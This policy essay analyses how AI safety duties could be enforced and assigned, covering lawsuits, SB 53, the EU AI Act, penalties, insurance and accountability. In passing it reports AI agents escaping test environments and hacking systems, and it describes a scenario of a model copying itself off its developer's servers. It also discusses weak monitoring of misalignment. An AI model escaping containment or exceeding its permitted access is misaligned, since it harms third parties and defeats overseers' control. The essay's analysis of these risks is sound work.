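Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. As evidence, they cite statements by the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

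Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and no AI law lets the groups enforce a duty of safety, so they are relying on the Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing that it diverted staff and money to respond to a threat to its mission, so the groups have a chance. But a judge would probably be more willing to order one company to fix its test environment than five companies to stop.

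### Why a breach is hard to prove

The developer holds most of the evidence. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's account of constructive engagement, and a court will have to decide which is right. Even with subpoena powers, the state was still arguing about access four months after a break-in that OpenAI had publicly admitted.

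Proof would have been even harder without the admission. Hugging Face's records could show that someone had attacked it, but investigators also had to connect the attack to one company's test. If a terrorist took advice from two companies' models, investigators might never work out which advice mattered.

Access alone doesn't solve the problem, as METR found when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The report had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess, published in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently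 ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will not last, because each more capable model weakens it. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A journalist or rival who read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably. Laws that rely on published reports have the same weakness unless an outsider can also see what the company withheld.

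The review also shows how much the burden of proof matters. If a regulator had to prove that a model's risk was high before stopping it, METR's findings wouldn't justify an order, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. If a developer instead had to prove that the risk was low before proceeding, the same findings wouldn't justify going ahead, at least under a strict standard. When the evidence is this thin, the party with the burden of proof loses, and existing laws put that burden on the government for most decisions.

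### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission can impose much larger fines than California's SB 53 allows, but it may lack the authority to penalise accidents during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

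Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. This exemption lets a university or a start-up experiment without first setting up compliance procedures. Read literally, it also means that a model could attack hospitals during a test without its developer breaching the Act, although laws on hacking and negligence would still apply.

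The Commission has at least two replies. First, the exemption covers only work done before release, and the models in the July attack included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Second, Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. Including that word would be odd if nothing done during development could count. The lawyers could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that the provider must then look back at how it was developed. That reading would leave an unreleased model uncovered during its riskiest tests.

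The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory. OpenAI never meant its agents to leave, so this exception may not apply to them even though they reached the open internet. That would perversely favour a company whose agents escaped by accident over one that ran a planned, supervised trial.

The Commission also could not fine anyone for breaching the duties in Article 55 until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack, although the duties had applied since August 2025. OpenAI would surely object to a fine for what happened in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it investigated how both companies have tested their models since then. It could also ask the EU's legislature to narrow the exemption so that it no longer covered tests of dangerous abilities in models above the computing threshold.

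### How large a penalty has to be

Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists their standard way of thinking about deterrence. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that it will have to pay a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The chance *p* combines detection and proof. If a regulator detects three breaches in ten and can prove half of those, *p* is 15 per cent, and the penalty has to be almost seven times the gain.

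Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day. If a company of that size skipped some safety tests, released a model a week early, and earned 5 per cent more that week as a result, it would gain about $65 million.

| Penalty | Equivalent in revenue | Chance of paying needed to deter the breach |
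|---|---|---|
| $1 million, once | 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | 4 hours | Even certainty is not enough |
| 3% of yearly turnover (about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate) | 11 days | Just over 3% |

Companies of this size could treat SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as a fee. The penalty becomes serious only if there are many violations. Eighty violations would cost up to $80 million, which would deter the breach if the chance of having to pay were above about 81 per cent.

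The European fine looks like a far better deterrent, but it is weaker against a fast-growing company because the AI Act bases the 3 per cent on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the largest fine in 2026 would be $168 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the new rate. The chance of having to pay that fine would need to be almost 39 per cent to deter the $65 million breach. To fix this, the Commission could ask legislators to let it use turnover from the latest four quarters instead.

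Revenue overstates how easily a company can pay a fine. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a $2 billion fine would hurt much more than "11 days" suggests. The formula also leaves out the engineers who might resign, the customers who might leave, and the executives who obey the law on principle. These pressures probably do more than a $1 million fine to make companies comply. But they are weakest when a breach is secret and developers are competing closely, which is when the public most needs the law to work.

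Making a company surrender the profits it made by breaking a rule, as Bonta proposes, deters violations only when combined with a further penalty. Without one, a company that is caught ends up where it started and one that isn't caught keeps everything, so breaking the rule still pays on average.

Suspending a model would be a much stronger threat than a fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce's first order could suspend a dangerous model for up to 45 days. If the model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $4.2 billion, roughly twice the 3 per cent fine at its current size. Unlike a fine, it would also stop the danger for as long as the model was suspended. However, thousands of businesses might depend on the model, and their complaints would make any official reluctant to suspend it. Developers know this, so they may take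 the threat less seriously.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a perfectly enforced duty to pay for all the harm a company causes stops working when the harm exceeds what the company owns. The company can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that amount. Steven Shavell (1986) named this *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and faces a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. A safeguard costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $50 billion of expected harm each year (1 per cent of $5 trillion), so society should want it. But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so the safeguard spares it only $5 billion of expected loss (1 per cent of $500 billion), and it saves $15 billion by doing without. Its calculation would be the same if the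 disaster did ten times as much damage.

A larger fine can't fix this, because the company is already losing everything. Its shareholders are even better protected, since the law normally limits their loss to what they paid for their shares. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). An investor who takes the warning literally has no reason to demand a lower share price for the risk of extinction, because the price won't matter to anyone if it happens.

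An existential catastrophe would destroy the courts as well as the company's money. So would some lesser catastrophes, such as a model helping its operators seize a government or leaving a country without working institutions. In Becker's formula, *p*, the probability of punishment, falls to zero in the cases that matter most. Criminal penalties have the same weakness, even though prison frightens executives who are indifferent to corporate fines.

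The remedy is to penalise dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes adding punitive damages to lawsuits over smaller accidents when the same conduct could have led to a harm too large for anyone to pay for. If the carelessness that led to a break-in also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster, a court would add $500 million to the damages for the break-in, so the company would pay for that risk while it was still solvent.

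Weil's proposal fits the Hugging Face attack very well, since the attack did modest damage and revealed a much larger danger. But lawyers for each side would produce experts who disagreed about the 1 in 10,000 figure by a factor of a thousand, and METR's experience suggests that nobody could settle their disagreement. The proposal would also need a change in the law, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. It depends on luck too, because a careless developer might have no small accident before a large one.

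For the largest harms, the most important duties are those that officials can enforce before anything goes wrong, such as running a test, keeping monitoring switched on, or waiting for approval. Failing to do any of these is a breach even if no one has been hurt yet, so a court can still act.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

Many governments make drivers buy insurance so that victims get paid even when the driver is poor. A law could similarly require every frontier developer to insure itself against harm to others. Insurers would charge careless companies more, giving them a financial reason to be careful now, even if any disaster were years away. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers, since they would have to pay for the harm. American insurers of steam boilers sent engineers to check the boilers in the nineteenth century for the same reason.

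Insurers learned which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody has the data needed to price one. EconoFact, an economics site, notes that insurers lack reliable figures on large AI losses. It cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need for possible litigation. The news site Semafor describes a more hopeful precedent, insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers lost heavily on it in the 2010s, then raised their prices, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk. But they learned from repeated losses, and an insurer can't learn that way from an event that would put it out of business.

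Insurers' capacity to pay is an even harder limit. Anthropic has warned investors that an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance didn't even fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also prefer risks that are numerous and independent, like house fires in different towns. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers' businesses on the same day.

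*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, proposes dividing the risk into layers. The plan includes better data on losses, licensed independent verifiers whose assessments would help insurers set prices, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The model for the backstop is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest.

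The shared layer is the most attractive part for AI. If five developers each had to contribute $20 billion after a disaster caused by any one of them, they would have a strong reason to watch one another and report rivals that cut corners. They might instead cover up for one another to keep the regulator away, but with that much at stake, the temptation to report seems stronger. The combined $100 billion would cover many serious accidents, but only a fiftieth of the $5 trillion disaster.

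The cap on liability is the least attractive part. It writes the judgment-proof problem into law, because companies know in advance that the public will pay for everything above a certain amount. An insurer likewise gains nothing by reducing a loss from ten times its policy limit to twice the limit. Congress could reduce the public subsidy by charging developers a yearly fee for the backstop, but it would have to set the fee without the data that insurers also lack.

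Compulsory insurance therefore seems worth having for harms up to some tens of billions of dollars, where it would compensate victims and pay for inspectors who don't depend on a government budget. Legislators should start by requiring only as much cover as insurers will sell, because requiring more would in effect ban frontier AI without a vote to do so. For larger harms, insurance would pay only the first part of the losses.

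## Does naming someone make prevention more likely?

Naming an organisation responsible for a safety duty may lead it to take more care, but everyone else may take less because they think somebody is already dealing with the problem. Naming helps only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Suppose five organisations could each notice a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A law then makes one of the five responsible for finding such flaws. If that organisation's chance rises to 95 per cent, the law is worthwhile even if the other four stop looking. But if its chance rises only to 50 per cent and the others' chances fall to 5 per cent each, the total drops to about 59 per cent. With the named organisation at 50 per cent, the law does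 harm once the others' chances fall from 20 per cent to below about 10 per cent each.

Nobody has measured these chances for AI companies. The available evidence comes from students, sunbathers, bankers and teams of AI agents.

### Hearing a cry for help

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom with other participants, whose voices were in fact recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. The student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. Of the students who believed that only they could hear him, 85 per cent went for help before his voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were.

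The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

A victim can be likely to get help even when each bystander is unlikely to give it. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single bystander. The main harm from having more bystanders was that help came later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about a 50 per cent chance of having got help, while a victim with five had no chance. Delay could also be the main danger if several companies noticed someone using their models to build a weapon and each waited for another to call the police.

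The largest and smallest groups contained only 13 students each, but later research supports the general finding. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. This means that a randomly chosen person who was alone would be more helpful than a randomly chosen person in company roughly 60 per cent of the time.

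The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those who were with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

The experiments don't show that companies will act when the stakes are high enough, because AI dangers are rarely as obvious as a large man attacking someone. An odd log entry or a test score that has crept upwards is closer to the case of the skinny man, where it's easy to doubt that anything is wrong. Unlike the students, companies also have months to think and commercial reasons to stay quiet. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how an engineer will respond to the log entry than about what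 her employer will decide to do.

### Being asked to watch

For *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), Moriarty staged thefts of a portable radio from an unattended blanket at Jones Beach, New York, in the summer of 1972. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), one in five people intervened if the owner had not spoken to them, compared with 95 per cent if she had asked them to keep an eye on her things. Moriarty found the same pattern in staged suitcase thefts in New York cafeterias. In a pretest for another staged theft, Austin's *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (1979) found that bystanders could not be expected to intervene without a prior verbal commitment.

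People at the beach who had agreed to watch were also more likely to notice the theft. This may be the most useful finding for AI, where many failures go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

However, Moriarty's sunbathers had agreed face to face to do a small favour for a few minutes, and the owner would soon be back to see whether the radio was still there. A company with a duty to watch for catastrophes might watch for decades without seeing one. Staff would leave, budgets would shrink, and those who remained would get bored. Airport screeners also rarely see guns in luggage, so some airports add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep them alert. A regulator could likewise send a developer realistic false alarms and check how quickly it responds.

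The beach experiment also doesn't show whether naming one person makes others less watchful. It compared people the owner had asked to watch with people she hadn't, but didn't test whether other sunbathers paid less attention after hearing someone agree to watch.

### A name beside every task in a bank

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," it concluded in 2013. Parliament responded by creating the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run it, quotes the commission's conclusion in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020).

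Since March 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. One manager might answer for the bank's finances and another for its computer systems. Managers must take "reasonable steps" to do their jobs properly, and the regulators can punish those who don't.

In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA warns against reading too much into a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample covered less than a tenth of those firms. In a separate survey, the share of bank employees who agreed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This result is more persuasive because employees have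 less reason to flatter a regulator, although the survey covered a wider range of staff over time.

Other studies mostly found similar effects on the named managers. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) examined a similar Australian law at 15 organisations and found that senior executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, a British trade association surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious, but it had less evidence of a change among other staff.

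The regime seems to have had this effect with very little punishment. Money Age's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine in the regime's first four and a half years. The cost of checking less senior staff has been harder to justify. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which could save firms roughly £230 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). An AI regulator that copied the regime would probably do best to name only a few powerful people at each company.

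The British evidence can't show whether the banks became safer, because every bank came under the rules at once. The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a better test. It required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to create the post with banks that already had one, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no evidence that the new officers had reduced it. One analysis weakly suggested that they had increased it.

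Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then bought far more of the new, untested derivatives. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, Pernell and Jung, 2017) suggests that trading managers policed their own risks less once the bank had an expert to do it. If so, naming one person made others more careless. The paper also suggests that the risk officers themselves favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk.

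Another possibility is that some officers had the title but little power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ellul and Yerramilli, which found that banks with strong, independent risk management took less risk. Those banks may have been cautious to begin with. Still, the two results are consistent if an officer's power matters more than whether the post exists.

All of this evidence is about ordinary financial risk. A bank's share price moves every day, so researchers can at least look for a change. Nobody can count how many AI catastrophes a safety officer has prevented, and a decade without a catastrophe might be luck.

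### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of naming on AI agents. In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

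The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each. Even a perfect program would therefore cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

A single agent usually chose more safely than a team of a project manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. Each coder tended to finish its own piece and leave the rest to others. Srinivasan and colleagues then tested various remedies, trying each one about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

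| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file | Caught about 26 percentage points more cases on average |
| Write a safety specification for the whole team | About 15 points more |
| Do both | About 32 points more |
| Tell every coder that it is personally responsible for the whole program's safety | No reliable improvement |
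| Require coders to pass safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| Have agents review one another's work | No reliable improvement |

Appointing a safety lead helped mainly because it made it more likely that some agent would test the finished program, discover harm and try to fix it. Differences in these steps accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Making everyone responsible did not reliably help, and neither did making one agent responsible for receiving other agents' concerns. A company whose safety officer does little more than read reports may be making the second mistake.

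This experiment also has an advantage over the one at the beach, because Srinivasan and colleagues judged the whole team's program. The result therefore includes any harm done if the other seven coders relaxed after the manager named a lead, and naming still helped on balance. It was less reliable in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. In that task, the safety lead needed the written specification as well, and even both together didn't always make the team as safe as the single agent.

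A developer that uses teams of AI agents could apply these findings immediately, but they carry over less well to an industry. All the agents shared a goal and ran on the same model, whereas AI companies compete, and one company's safety lead can't change another's code. The harm was also easy to find once an agent looked, since more than a quarter of the patients had sepsis, but people testing for a disaster that has never happened have no such examples.

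### When the named actor fails

Suppose a law requires each of five developers to monitor how people use its models, and one of them quietly dismisses its monitoring team. Do the other four, which have fully complied with the law, now have to do more?

David Miller argued in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011) that justice does not require people who have done their fair share to do more when others default. Responsibility for the rest stays with those who defaulted. The four companies might have humanitarian reasons to help, but nobody could demand it of them as a matter of justice. This view protects conscientious companies from having to do careless companies' share, and it gives careless companies no assurance that their rivals will do it for them.

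Anja Karnein replied in 2014 that fairness should settle how the helpers divide the burden, not whether the people in danger get help. If a storm sinks one of two lifeboats, the other crew clearly has to rescue more people. To someone in the water, it makes no difference whether the first boat sank or its crew chose to stay ashore. The second crew can complain about the first crew afterwards. Zofia Stemplowska has also defended a duty to do more than one's fair share in such cases.

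Robert Goodin's view that assigned duties derive from general ones leads to the same conclusion, because the job returns to everyone else if the first crew fails to do it. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin based responsibility on who is vulnerable to whose choices. If the first crew doesn't turn up, the swimmers depend on whoever is next best placed to save them, and that person has a backup duty. It seems to follow that potential backups must pay enough attention to notice when the first crew is missing.

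Miller's critics have the stronger case where many lives are at risk, because the potential victims haven't treated anyone unfairly. But his complaint on behalf of the conscientious companies is reasonable, and the best response is to make the defaulting company repay them. A legislature could avoid much of the dispute by writing backup duties into the law from the start, so that stepping in is part of each company's fair share. The American nuclear industry's shared insurance does this with duties to pay.

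A backup might make the named company less careful, but the two together will usually still catch more dangerous flaws than the company would alone. If the company catches 90 per cent of them and the backup catches 80 per cent of those the company misses, together they catch 98 per cent. The company's own rate would have to fall to 50 per cent before the pair caught only the 90 per cent that the company originally caught alone. This works only if the backup doesn't miss the same flaws as the company, so it should use different tests.

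Companies can't always make up for another company's failure. If one of five companies doesn't install a safeguard on its models, the other four can't install it, but they can still warn customers, tell the authorities and keep their own safeguards ready.

Companies have sometimes planned to do less when a rival fails to do its part. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. Lowering them makes sense if they can no longer prevent any harm. If they still can, even Miller's view would require Anthropic to keep them, since a rival's failure doesn't reduce anyone else's fair share.

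### A false sense of security

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's present AI law. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Newsom warned that focusing on those models alone could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. By this reasoning, if the law names a few companies, people may stop worrying about the rest.

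The worry is plausible, but it is an odd reason to name nobody. The next year Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers but requires less of them, so it gives people less reason to feel reassured. A better response would be to state openly which models the law leaves out and assign an agency to monitor them.

Even if a law covered every developer, their plans would leave some dangers uncovered. Mengesha observes that companies' safety policies specify what each company will do about its own models, but not how it will work with others when prevention fails. One of his examples is a cyberattack that spreads until it disrupts safety procedures in biological laboratories. The developer may have a plan for hacking and the laboratory a plan for leaks, but possibly neither plan specifies who should contact whom.

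In another of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. The developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's machine, and the cloud company that owns the machine may not know the copy is there. Officials may not hear about it either, since California's reporting rules have gaps. Even if they all knew, they might disagree about whether an escaped copy that has done nothing else yet is an emergency.

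Mengesha proposes a public register of plans for such cases. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of infrastructure such as power grids would then each file a plan setting out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. If a developer and a cloud company each planned to wait for the other, the register's staff could spot the problem before the crisis. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

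The register could itself create a false sense of security. Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or treat filing a plan as preparation enough. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. They would also be cheap, and a few willing companies and one agency could start them without a new law.

### Scapegoats

The person named as responsible for a task is also the easiest to blame. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and as many as 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. They did not fine its chief executive, but in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the system's supplier was ready.

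Checking on the supplier was part of Abarca's job, so holding him responsible was not obviously unfair. It would have been unfair if the board had set a launch date that he had no power to change. A scapegoat takes the blame for something they couldn't have prevented, or all the blame for something many people caused.

An AI company could easily create a scapegoat. It might appoint a head of catastrophic risk, give her two assistants and no say over releases, and dismiss her after the first serious accident. The public would see someone punished, while the executives who had rushed the release kept their jobs and prepared the next one. Her successor would also learn to keep quiet about near misses, which a regulator most needs to hear about.

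The risk of blame doesn't seem to have scared people away from British banking. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes interviews that didn't support reports of candidates for senior jobs demanding "danger money". One reason may be that the law requires managers to take reasonable steps, not to succeed. A manager who warned the board in writing and did what she could has a good defence even if the bank fails.

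AI laws that name an individual should include the same defence. They should also let that person delay a release, just as the safety lead in the sepsis experiment could change any file. If the chief executive overrules the named person, the company should have to record who made the decision and why, so that investigators know whom to question if the model later causes harm.

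## Who may assign these duties, and what does that cost in legitimacy?

Suppose the largest of the five AI companies owns the data centres that the other four rent. It draws up an excellent plan for dividing the safety work, with a task suited to each company, and threatens to cut off any rival that refuses. The rivals may have good reason to do the tasks, because somebody must. But the order gives them no further reason except fear of being cut off, since having a good plan doesn't give a company the authority to impose it.

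The company lacks legitimacy, the justified standing to make rules that others have reason to obey. Legislatures and regulators can lose some of their own legitimacy through the way they assign duties. Companies then put less effort into obeying rules they think illegitimate, and the next government can repeal those rules more easily.

### Where a right to rule comes from

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities provide a service. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, and an authority is normally legitimate over someone who would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. A hiker in thick fog, for example, is more likely to get home if she does what the mountain guide tells her. Raz later added that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself, so an authority could be legitimate over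 checking a model for help with nerve agents but not over the choice of a spouse.

This kind of authority can bind one person and not another. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might owe the government no obedience on the safety of drugs, and a developer could likewise argue that it understands its models better than any official does. The developer may well be right, but a company that loses sales with every week of testing has a motive to find its model safe. Even five perfectly informed companies would need somebody to choose a common safeguard and starting date, which a regulator can do with modest expertise. On harder questions, the regulator's authority depends on its staff. If Congress creates an office without funding it, as the FRONTIER Act now before the U.S. House of Representatives might, the lack of funding weakens the office's right to give orders as well as its ability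 to enforce them.

Stephen Darwall objected to Raz's account of authority, arguing that expertise doesn't create a right to command. If I would retire richer by obeying a financial expert, I am foolish to ignore her, but I haven't wronged her and she may not punish me. So Raz's account may explain when companies would be wise to obey a regulator without explaining why the regulator has the right to fine them.

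Thomas Christiano gives a democratic account of legitimacy in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). He starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, and that everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. A group that imposes its view on the rest, even a wise one, he argues, treats their judgement as worth less than its own. An equal say lets people see that they count equally. For AI, this means that elected legislators should decide how much danger the public will accept in return for new medicines or faster growth, and should be able to overrule or abolish the regulator. Experts can then work out which tests serve that choice.

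There is no such vote for the whole world. Allen Buchanan, who had earlier hoped that businesses would perfect their own duties, proposed a standard for international bodies with the political scientist Robert Keohane in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Democratic states must continue to consent to the body, and it must meet three further conditions:

- It does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
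- It provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not.
- Its conduct broadly matches its own stated procedures and goals.

Outsiders must also be able to get the information they need to check all this, and to challenge the body's goals as well as its performance. Buchanan and Keohane require less than full justice because people who disagree about justice still need institutions.

An international body for testing AI models could meet this standard without a world election, but not if it hid its findings or failed to carry out inspections it had promised. A panel of highly skilled, unelected engineers would have a strong claim to authority under Raz's account but a weak one under Christiano's. A regulator with competent staff, a mandate from legislators and open records would do fairly well on all three accounts. Most real proposals give up some of these strengths in exchange for other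 benefits.

### Rules for a handful of companies

A legislature that can write a rule for one company can use that power to reward friends and ruin critics. Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), therefore listed generality first among the requirements of a legal system. The US Constitution includes a narrow version of this requirement by forbidding bills of attainder, laws that punish an identifiable person or group without a trial.

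After a leak shut down Con Edison's Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature declared that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from passing the cost of the shutdown on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 as a bill of attainder, because the legislature had in effect convicted one company and set its punishment. But in 2024 another appeals court upheld a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The judges thought the law's purpose was national security rather than punishment.

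AI safety laws are on firmer ground than either of these. They define companies by computing power and money, govern future conduct, and cover any company that later meets the definition. Few companies reach the FRONTIER Act's highest tier because few spend $10 billion on AI in three years. If the danger is concentrated in those companies, a rule for every software firm would be more general but much less sensible. Suspicion would be reasonable if Congress had covered only companies with revenue between $5.1 billion and $5.3 billion, or had responded to the attack on Hugging Face by fining OpenAI directly.

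### When a company drafts its own duties

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim (2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

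| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register, and certify themselves |
| Can officials set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Restricted | Restricted |
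| Can state legislatures or courts suspend a model because of catastrophic risk? | Not expressly barred | Barred |

The court would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. But, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out in Hashim's article, nothing requires the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In June Anthropic's own chief executive, Amodei, had proposed modelling AI rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without first seeking a court order.

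A company that drafts its own duties can leave out the ones it would find hardest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. But a draft is only a proposal, and developers know things that congressional staff don't. Hashim says Anthropic's text improves on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Campaigners write bills too, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped to draft SB 1047 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

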